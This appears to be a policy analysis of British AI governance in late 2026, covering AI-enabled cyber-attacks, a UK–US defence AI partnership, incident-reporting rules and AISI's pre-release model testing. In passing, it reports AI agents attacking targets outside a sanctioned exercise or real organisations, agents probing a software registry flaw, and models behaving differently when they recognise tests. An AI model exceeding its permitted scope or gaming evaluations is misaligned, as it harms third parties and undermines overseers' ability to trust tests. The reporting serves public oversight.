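National security is a separate concern because it involves people deliberately using AI to do harm. There is strong evidence that AI is getting better at hacking. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months, Woollacott reports. That raises the growth in task length over a year from almost threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models since then have improved even faster.

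On 1 December, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, told organisations to reassess their risks (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Two models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test's designers had not planted a flaw for the models to find.

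Evidence about real attacks is less clear. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Woollacott specifies that these were attacks reported to the NCSC. If that is right, November had more than six times the monthly average of the previous six months. Without the totals, though, nobody can tell whether attacks rose from 5 a month to 40 or from 500 to 4,000.

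Reported attacks can also rise because people report more. Victims who have been reading about AI all autumn are more likely to look for signs of it and mention it to the NCSC. A sixfold increase is a lot for better reporting to explain, but it could do so if hardly anyone was looking before.

The NCSC's other statements suggest that part of the rise is real. On 24 November it described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It plausibly attributed this to hacking software designed for testing defences, which had become widely available, along with cheap and capable open models. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, also quotes the agency as saying "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Three weeks earlier, officials had said that companies were finding and fixing far more software flaws, while experts had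 not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. AI therefore seems to be making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and the NCSC's advice is still to get the basics right.

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, came on Thursday 26 November. The department took online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reported that universal credit, which millions of people claim, was back online by 2 December, but pension and disability services were still offline.

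Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated a cyberattack "enabled using AI tools", and later in the same answer said the government was "confirming" it. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Downing Street said only that day that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, said his department thought the attackers had acted deliberately and maliciously, with the help of AI tools.

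The government has yet to identify a suspect or say what the attackers did, which agency assessed AI's role, or whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. It says there is no evidence so far that anyone took personal data. The attack's speed is some evidence of AI involvement, but hackers were using fast automated programs long before language models existed. AI involvement is probably the best guess, since the government has seen the technical evidence, but outsiders cannot yet treat it as proven.

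Such an attack might also succeed simply because the government's own cybersecurity is weak. In January the government admitted that its approach had failed for years, and that it could not meet its target of protecting every public body from known weaknesses by 2030. Better maintenance would help against hackers whether or not they use AI.

The cyber evidence therefore supports Burnham's premise about risk more than it supports his remedy. If attackers are using cheap open models to exploit old flaws, standards for the most advanced models would not directly affect them. The better argument for those standards is that open models tend to gain frontier models' abilities some months later, and no government can recall an open model once it has been released.

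## The AI defence partnership with the United States

Burnham also announced at the General Assembly that Britain was developing "a new AI defence partnership with the United States" to protect its critical national infrastructure, the British term for essential systems such as power, water and communications. Stan noted that Burnham gave no further detail.

The Prime Minister's Office had published slightly more detail that morning in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). It called the arrangement an "AI and Autonomy partnership", where autonomy means a machine's ability to operate without a person directing each move. It said the partnership would help Britain detect threats and deter adversaries "from sea lanes to air space". That description leaves out computer networks, although Britain was already worried about AI-assisted cyber-attacks.

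It is unclear whether the partnership existed yet. Burnham told the General Assembly that "we are developing" one, and according to the release he would announce "the launch of work" on it, but in his quote in the same release he refers to it as already in place. The two governments had probably agreed to work together and chosen the offices that would do the work, but had not yet settled the substance.

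### The two defence offices

The British side is the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or RAID. Keir Starmer launched it in June 2026, a few weeks before he lost office, to get AI tools to the armed forces faster than normal procurement allows. According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, it reports directly to the head of the armed forces, Chief of the Defence Staff Sir Richard Knighton. Knighton said he was determined that it should not be "just another piece of window dressing". RAID is separate from Lord Vallance's civilian AI Taskforce, which works on growth and public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

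RAID's first jobs included processing intelligence quickly enough to help commanders make decisions, and using AI to draw up military plans. Neither is specifically about protecting infrastructure, so either the partnership gives RAID a new task or the word "infrastructure" is being used loosely.

The taskforce also has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. The government promised that it would still follow strict policies and assurance processes, and said it would set up an advisory group that includes ethics experts. Those promises can be consistent with the exemptions if RAID skips only purchasing rules and paperwork, but the launch announcement does not list the controls it may skip, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concern safety.

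The American partner is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Pentagon created the office in 2022 to spread the use of data and AI across the military. In 2025 the office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with several frontier developers, including Google and OpenAI, so it is a large customer of the companies whose models Burnham wants to bring under global standards.

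Both offices exist to get AI into military use sooner, not to regulate it, and people would normally judge them by how much they deliver and how fast.

### What "trusted, interoperable capabilities" means

Downing Street said the two offices would speed up the delivery of "trusted, interoperable capabilities". Two countries' systems are interoperable if they can exchange information and work together. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* gives an example from July 2025, when an Australian patrol aircraft carried AI algorithms that Australia, Britain and the United States had developed together. The algorithms analysed data from the three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating devices that listen for submarines, and found submarines faster than human operators could alone. Britain flies the same type of aircraft, so it could in principle use the same software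 and share its sonobuoy data.

In another test, the Royal Navy communicated with one of its uncrewed submarines from the other side of the world while it was underwater (Royal Navy, 2025). The navy called this "interchangeability", which is more demanding than interoperability because one country's people or equipment must be able to stand in for another's.

"Trusted" is less clear, and the release does not define it. In military work it usually means that commanders have evidence that a system will do what its designers intended in the conditions where they plan to use it, and that nobody has tampered with it. If Britain and the United States share software, each must either accept the other's evidence or repeat the tests. Repeating the tests takes time, and RAID is meant to save time. Accepting the other's evidence is risky because a flaw in the shared software that makes an American aircraft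 miss a submarine would make a British one miss it too.

### AUKUS and the torpedo test

The same release announced that a British undersea drone had fired an American torpedo as part of AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021. The pact's first pillar is supplying Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and the second covers other advanced military technology, including AI and undersea drones. The AI defence partnership is supposed to build on AUKUS technology, but the release names no Australian body as a member.

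The drone, Excalibur, is a 12-metre experimental vessel that MSubs built in Plymouth. The Royal Navy received it in January and uses it to test equipment and build "trust in autonomy", according to Naval Today's *UK’s first uncrewed submarine delivered* (2026). On 13 September it launched a Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo, a weapon for sinking ships and submarines, at a test range in north-west Scotland. Engineers had fitted the drone for the test with a specialist system to fire and control the torpedo, according to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*.

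Downing Street called this a "historic live firing". *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that the torpedo was an exercise version, and *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) describes it as inert. Neither Britain nor the United States had previously launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel, though Rafidiarimanda points out that Ukraine had already used armed uncrewed vessels in war.

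The test showed that a British drone can carry and launch an American weapon. Engineers had to make the mechanical fittings, electrical connections and software work together. A navy that can do this could load its ally's torpedoes when its own run out.

The test provides almost no evidence about AI. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) does not mention AI in its account of the firing, and nothing in the official descriptions suggests that software found a target or decided when to shoot. A vessel without a crew may follow a pre-programmed route or take orders over a communications link. The harder questions about who or what gives the order come in the next phase, Project CUTLASS, which will cover command and control and how to use such vessels in combat. It will use a different drone, made by the American company Anduril.

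Other recent AUKUS exercises are closer to the partnership's stated purpose. In July, Australian and American forces tested undersea systems off Hawaii in scenarios about protecting seabed infrastructure, the Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported. Rafidiarimanda also describes Exercise Lanternfish, six weeks of trials in which the three navies worked on joining many kinds of undersea drone into a single surveillance network, which is roughly what a system to guard cables and pipelines would need. Downing Street publicised the torpedo instead, which makes the partnership look more aggressive than Burnham described it.

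### What the governments have not published

Since the speech, neither government appears to have published a text of the partnership, a budget, a timetable or any limits on use. It is therefore unclear which projects the two offices will pursue, how much Britain will pay, who will own the results, or whether the work includes software that helps choose targets. Britain's Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, but that is a national total, not money for this partnership.

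*PM meeting with President Trump of the United States* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's account of Burnham's meeting with Trump on the day of the speech, covers trade, migration, Iran, Ukraine and the Falkland Islands, but mentions neither AI nor the partnership. Governments choose what to put in these summaries, so the two men may still have discussed the partnership. The omission suggests, though, that Downing Street did not regard it as a main result of the meeting.

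Only a month earlier, Britain published the outline of a similar deal with Ukraine. The UK government's *Joint declaration of intent* sets out three strands of cooperation, between governments, companies and universities, and includes "joint assurance", meaning that the two sides check together that systems work as they should. Some secrecy is normal in defence, and details such as a list of undersea sensors would be expected to stay secret. But if Britain can publish this much about a deal with a country at war, it could presumably do the same for its deal with the United States.

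Existing British policy presumably still applies to whatever the partnership builds. In the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers promised to use AI safely and responsibly to add to what service personnel can do, and said they were still assessing how the existing legal and safety rules might need to change. These commitments are general and bind only the British side of the joint project.

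### Using AI for defence and making AI safe

The announcement mixed two activities that are easy to confuse. Using AI for defence means applying it to military tasks, such as spotting hostile submarines, in order to outperform opponents. Making AI safe means ensuring that a system does what people intend and does not give anyone the means to cause a catastrophe. Success in making AI safe benefits every country, including rivals.

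Britain already had an AI safety agreement with the United States. In 2024 the two governments arranged for their AI safety institutes to develop common ways of testing models and to carry out at least one joint test, as the IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI* reported. The new partnership involves different offices and has a different purpose, but Burnham presented it as part of ensuring that AI is "harnessed for good", the same language he used for his global plans.

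The two activities overlap. An army needs its AI to be reliable, so military testing can find problems that matter to everyone. The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test should worry generals at least as much as civilian inspectors. But even a perfectly reliable weapon can make the world more dangerous, and reliability tests would not reveal that.

### Can Britain seek restraint while joining a military effort?

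One objection is that Burnham was asking the world to agree on shared limits while joining a military AI project with one of the two main rivals. Downing Street said the partnership would strengthen "both countries' technological edge", and officials in Beijing will assume this means an edge over China. If they expect Britain and the United States to put better AI into their armed forces, they have more reason to develop their own military AI quickly and less reason to accept standards that might slow them down. The partnership could also weaken Britain's claim to be a neutral broker.

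As far as Burnham gave an answer, he treated both projects as ways of keeping people safe. A country can defend a power cable from sabotage and also agree that nobody should release a model that helps people build biological weapons. Governments have combined military cooperation with arms control before. Britain signed a nuclear weapons agreement with the United States in 1958, and five years later joined the United States and the Soviet Union in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban did some good even though all three countries kept their weapons.

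That precedent shows that military alliances and shared limits can coexist, but it makes Burnham's position look slightly stronger than it is. Governments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from a long way off, so they did not have to trust one another very much. Nobody can yet detect from abroad what a company or an army is doing with an AI model. Standards for AI will therefore depend more on trust, which military competition reduces.

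How rivals respond will depend largely on what the partnership builds. A network of sensors around Britain's seabed cables would threaten only those who tamper with the cables. Software for planning attacks, or a fleet of armed undersea drones, would give rivals a much better reason to speed up. The published description is broad enough to include all of these. Publishing some limits would be the easiest way for Burnham to answer the objection, because other governments would then have less reason to assume the worst.

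In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) accept that Britain can build up military AI responsibly, but argue that rapid investment without mandatory testing and openness about how the forces use it may undermine the security it is meant to provide. One of their examples is an American strike on a school during the war with Iran. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the mistake. If that account is right, human oversight is not enough when the overseers have no time or means to check the information.

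They also report fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch", meaning that Washington could disable or withdraw technology that British forces depend on. The fear has some basis, since the Trump administration had already cut off foreign access to one of Anthropic's models. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, agrees that Britain gives up some sovereignty by using American defence technology, but thinks Britain can develop its own advanced capabilities within the alliance. A partnership could help with that if British engineers can understand and modify the shared systems, but it would further reduce sovereignty if they receive finished American products that they cannot inspect.

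### Whether the proposed standards cover military uses

Burnham does not appear to have said whether his global standards would apply to armed forces. In the passages that reporters quoted, he spoke only of frontier AI in general, and there was no draft text to clarify their scope.

Past agreements suggest that governments will leave military AI out. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Britain signed in 2024, excludes national defence. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe AI dealt only with the "non-military domain". The United States, China and Russia would each be very unlikely to accept a G20 text that let outsiders examine their weapons.

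A military exclusion would be easy to write but hard to apply, because armies increasingly use versions of the models everyone else uses. If a standard applies to the model, the developer would have to test it whoever the customer was, and the military would get some of the benefit. If it applies to particular uses, a defence ministry could use the same model without following the standard. Even a rule requiring developers to test every model before public release might not cover a version with fewer safeguards that a company supplies only to an army.

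## What a global standard for AI could mean

Whether Burnham's standards would apply to an army, or even a company, depends on what kind of rule he had in mind. He asked for "a single set of global principles and standards". A principle is a general aim that governments or companies endorse without specifying how to measure compliance. A standard is a written requirement specific enough for someone to check whether a developer has met it. For example, "developers should be open about accidents" is a principle, while "report a serious accident to the regulator within five days" is a standard, provided the text also defines "serious".

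Neither word settles whether anyone has to obey. Anyone judging a G20 text will have to ask both how precise it is and what force it has, because a company can make a precise promise that no court will enforce, and a parliament can pass a binding law in vague language.

### Six kinds of rule

A rule for frontier AI could take several forms besides principles. A technical standard comes from a specialist body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), usually after years of committee work. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise. A code of practice tied to law is a detailed guide that companies can follow to show that they comply with that law. A treaty is an agreement between countries that binds those that ratify it.

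| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Governments, often through the UN, G20 or OECD | Nobody in law | Usually nobody | Criticism |
| Technical standard | Committees of experts, many from industry | Those who adopt it, or whose customers or governments require it | Auditors and testing bodies | Loss of a certificate or a contract |
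| Voluntary commitment | The company, sometimes with governments | The company, on its word | The company, its staff and the press | Bad publicity, unless a law makes the promise enforceable |
| Code tied to law | Experts appointed by a regulator | Companies that sign | The regulator | An inquiry into whether the company broke the statute |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | Regulators and courts | Fines or removal from the market |
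| Treaty | Governments | Countries that ratify it | Other members or an international body | Diplomatic pressure, sometimes arbitration |

### One deadline in six forms

Suppose governments agree that a developer must report a serious safety incident within a fixed time. As a principle, this becomes something like "developers should be accountable for harm and open about it", which sets no deadline for a developer to miss. Governments find it easy to agree on language that general. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution of principles on AI that the United States had proposed and more than 100 countries had co-sponsored, according to *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* (Harris, 2024).

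A technical standard would supply the missing definitions of which incidents count, when the reporting period starts and what facts a report must contain. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven choices in designing such a system, starting with the policy's purpose. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework in 2025, which is in effect a shared form. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says that the EU wants its separate incident rules for high-risk AI systems to align with that framework. Companies can ignore the form, though, until a government or a customer insists on it.

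Six days before Burnham spoke, OpenAI voluntarily committed to publishing straightforward cases of misbehaving models within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer, so the loosest deadline applies to the incidents outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI also decides which category a case falls into, and an employee who disagrees can appeal only to senior leadership. The earliest of the six incidents it disclosed that day had happened the previous October.

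The European Union has both a statute and a code. Article 55 of its AI Act tells developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The act does not turn that phrase into a number of days, but the accompanying code does. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code, gives four deadlines for a first report:

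- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

The reporting period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

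The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a developer may show in another way that it complies with the act. Missing one of the code's deadlines is therefore not an offence in itself, but it would give the AI Office good reason to ask whether the company had broken the act. The office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

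California put its deadline in the statute itself. As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

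No AI treaty sets a deadline of this kind, but the International Health Regulations show what one might look like. They legally require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international health emergency, though they impose no fines. A government can report only what its hospitals tell it. Under an AI version, it would rely on developers in the same way, so each country that joined would still need a national law requiring developers to report to it.

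### What happens when a real incident occurs

The Hugging Face break-in in July is a good test of these texts. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that European law required OpenAI to report it, and OpenAI did tell the AI Office. The break-in was a cybersecurity breach, so the code's deadline for reporting it was five days.

In California the answer is less clear. SB 53 counts an incident as critical if it involves death or bodily injury, or if it causes a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing reported about the break-in comes close to meeting either condition. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of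 a catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the break-in qualifies. OpenAI therefore had a five-day deadline for reporting its worst publicly known incident of this kind in Brussels, but quite possibly had no deadline in its home state.

Europe's wording has gaps too. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about a May incident in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks. It also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this case does not fit cleanly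 into any of the code's categories.

The word "serious" is the problem. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* warned in 2025 that the code left the criteria for reporting open, which gives companies some leeway. Companies will tend to use that leeway when deciding whether to report incidents that embarrass them. An agent-filled website may do little damage, but it is the kind of early warning a regulator would want.

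A deadline also starts only when the developer notices the incident. OpenAI learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face, so the time limit under either law would have started then. A shorter limit would not have reduced the delay before that, and a standard for monitoring would have helped more.

### What already exists

The OECD adopted the oldest of the international texts, its AI principles, in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI that is safe, transparent and accountable. According to Stal's *AI and the G20*, the G20 drew on them for its own non-binding principles in 2019.

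The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, went into more detail with its Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. The code calls for developers to assess risks throughout a model's life and share information about incidents, but sets no deadline. In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. This makes companies easier to compare, although the answers are self-reported.

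The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. One of the companies, Zhipu AI, is Chinese, so the commitments are one of the few frontier safety texts with signatories from both sides of the Pacific. But each company sets its own limit. A year later, the California Legislature found that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient, and gave this as a reason for making reporting mandatory.

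The best-known technical standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It describes how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how they correct mistakes. An auditor can certify that a company meets it. The certificate shows that the company has a process for handling risks, but not that any particular model is safe.

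In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a working test system. He argues that China, unlike other countries, has understood that standards bodies make the real rules when governments cannot agree on treaties. If he is right, Britain and its allies would benefit from sending more engineers to those bodies' committees, whatever happens at the G20.

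National AI institutes have worked together since November 2024 in a network whose founding members included Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. They have jointly tested the same models to find out why different teams get different results. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The network issues no rules, but any standard that relies on testing will need its results.

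The more detailed of these texts agree that developers should look for severe risks before they release a model, protect its weights from theft and report incidents. They differ first on whom the rules cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, while California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. California also makes large developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, normally every three months. The EU's code asks for risk assessment throughout development but applies to models that developers put on the European market. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, whereas OpenAI voluntarily promised to publish its own.

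The approaches also conflict. The EU's code invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on grave risks before the science is complete. In their September 2026 statement, G20 members, including the EU, favoured rules about harms that people can already demonstrate.

### Is one set better than many?

Burnham's third premise was that one shared set of standards is better than many. The obvious argument is that it would save work. After a serious incident, a developer may have to write separate reports for the EU and California, with different definitions and deadlines. Other countries may add their own requirements. Companies might disagree, but I don't think the cost to them is a major concern. The experts who drafted the EU's code expected it to cover only 5 to 15 developers, all of which can afford the paperwork.

 

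Governments probably lose more than companies do. If every regulator counts incidents differently, nobody can total them or tell whether they are getting worse. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) adds that incompatible rules increase uncertainty and erode trust. It recommends a single framework with annexes that governments can negotiate one at a time.

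The other argument is that without common rules, companies will move to the country with the laxest rules, or governments will relax their own to attract them. This argument is fairly weak for the sale of AI, because a developer that wants European customers has to follow European law wherever its offices are. It is much stronger for development, because a company can train a model and use it internally in a country that doesn't regulate either activity. AISI's letter suggests that some of the most serious risks arise at that stage. A common minimum would help if the lax country signed and enforced it.

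These two arguments call for different kinds of standard. A minimum that any government may exceed is enough to prevent a race to the laxest country, but saving companies from duplicate work requires identical rules everywhere or an agreement to accept one another's reports. "A single set" could mean either, and countries with strict rules will want to know which before they sign.

### Three objections and the replies to them

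Critics can fairly say that a text everyone accepts will be as weak as its most reluctant signatory wants. The G20's September statement is recent evidence. Even China and Russia backed it, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). MeriTalk reports that technical standards are one of the six areas it covers, but TechRepublic notes that major differences over oversight and safety remain. Everyone could sign presumably because the statement left those differences unresolved.

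Supporters reply that a weak text can be a first step. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* calls governance norms "sticky" once countries have set them, even though G20 declarations are non-binding. But a weak norm can also last, and companies could then cite it against any government that wanted stricter rules. A clause stating that the text is a minimum would solve much of this problem.

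A second objection is that governments would be setting rules before anyone knows how to measure the risks. Such rules can quickly become outdated. Only a handful of models once exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations, but the experts who drafted the code cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. They wanted regular reviews of their chapter, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If progress continues at the pace METR found at Anthropic, even a two-year cycle may be too slow. A G20 standard would be harder to revise than the EU's threshold because every member would have to agree.

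This is a strong objection to global limits on models' abilities and to pass marks in tests that models can recognise as tests. It is a weaker objection to incident reporting. A developer can report that a model has broken into another company's systems without having to predict the model's abilities, and such reports provide some of the data researchers need. Governments could agree on reporting now and leave the limits until the measurements improve.

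The third objection is that countries learn from one another's mistakes only if they try different things. Europe sorts incidents by the type of harm, California mostly by its scale, and OpenAI by how much investigation a case needs. Within weeks of the AI Office gaining its powers, the German website had exposed a gap in the European categories. All the G20 countries would have had that gap if they had copied Europe.

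Countries could share definitions and report forms while keeping their own deadlines and penalties. This would meet the usual objection to national experiments, that they teach little unless people can compare the results. The need for comparison doesn't justify identical deadlines, since nobody yet knows whether a two-day or a fifteen-day deadline produces better reports.

Burnham's premise is therefore convincing for a common vocabulary, a shared report form and a minimum duty to report, but much less convincing for a complete global rulebook. The United States may also accept these limited measures more readily. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that in 2025 the United States preferred coalitions and standards it could help shape over a single regime led by the UN.

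Existing laws would give such a standard some force. The EU's code says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they approach international standards and fines them if they break their own published frameworks. A developer that wrote a G20 reporting standard into its framework could therefore be fined in California for ignoring it. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. That clause does not extend to foreign rules, but a similar one that did would let a developer file a single report without every country having to pass the same law.

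## Government access to frontier models: voluntary testing or law

From an incident report, a government learns only what a company has noticed. Burnham wanted more, and told the General Assembly that global standards should provide "the transparency and access we need". Transparency and access require different things of a developer.

Transparency means the developer tells the government what it knows, such as which dangerous abilities its own tests have found, while access means the government's experts can examine the model themselves. A company could share every test result but refuse to let anyone else test the model, or let outsiders test a finished model without disclosing how it behaved in training.

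Company reports and government tests are each of little use alone. Reports depend on how carefully the company looks for problems, and OpenAI's monitoring missed the July break-in. Testing gives a government only a short time with a model, which may recognise the tests, and leaves out what the company's staff noticed over months of using it.

### How AISI tests a model

Britain gets its access through AISI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on release on 3 September, shows how this works when a company cooperates.

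AISI can test a model only if its developer offers it. Leading companies voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, as Stan (2026) explained in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. AISI's recent published tests cover models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

AISI also needs access to the model without its usual protections. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that detect and block hacking, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with these switched off to see what it would attempt. Ordinary customers cannot switch them off, so this access is one of the main things AISI gains from a company's goodwill.

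AISI then gave the model a hacking exercise and watched whether it attacked anything outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the whole setting, including the targets, a sensible precaution after AISI's agents had attacked real organisations in July. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reported that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on.

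AISI published that finding on 28 September, 25 days after the model's public release. OpenAI may well have heard it earlier, since that is the purpose of advance testing, but AISI could not have delayed the release.

Neither the government nor the companies appear to have released the testing agreements, so outsiders cannot tell what AISI may publish or whether a company can veto or delay a report. The GPT-6 Astra result was unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that any veto is weak or that OpenAI chose not to use it.

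AISI's latest evaluation is a better argument for access. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, a mock company network whose design had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI published the evaluation on 1 December, the same day as the NCSC's warning. One public body found out what a model could do and another warned the people who needed to know, which is roughly the "preparedness" Burnham had in mind.

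AISI ran these tests with safeguards off too, and cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. They show what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them.

The largest limit of pre-release testing is that it comes too late to catch dangers from a company's own use of a model in development work. Companies use their best models internally for months before release, as AISI noted in its letter. The tests can still catch a model that would be dangerous to sell.

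### How Washington interrupted the testing

The arrangement broke down in the same week that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic had made the model available only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. The British government depends on the company's goodwill and had little room to criticise it. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

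Two days after Burnham's speech, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though Stan names only Mythos 5.1. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

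This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at hacking may find flaws in American government systems, and officials would like to fix those before more people can use it. But British systems may have the same flaws, and British officials would have to wait to find out. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) had already reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI.

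On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and said Britain had worked closely with the United States on it. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be cautious, because the White House had suspended British access with a request and could do so again.

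### The pressure for a law

By the time of Burnham's speech, British officials had also told developers that Britain expected full visibility over new models and had threatened to legislate for transparency, Hits Radio reported. In a letter to Liam Byrne the day after the speech, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the previous week. Developers had some reason to doubt the threat, because Labour had been promising binding rules since its 2024 manifesto.

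In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for dedicated AI legislation. It described the existing law as patchy and confused, and objected that developers could pass liability on to the often weaker organisations that use their systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, although bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support.

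Some MPs also worried that the government and the companies were too close. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) how Matt Clifford could lobby for Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research, and called this a clear conflict of interest. Voluntary access depends on good relations between officials and companies, but ties like these make it harder for outsiders to tell whether companies are cooperating with the government or influencing it.

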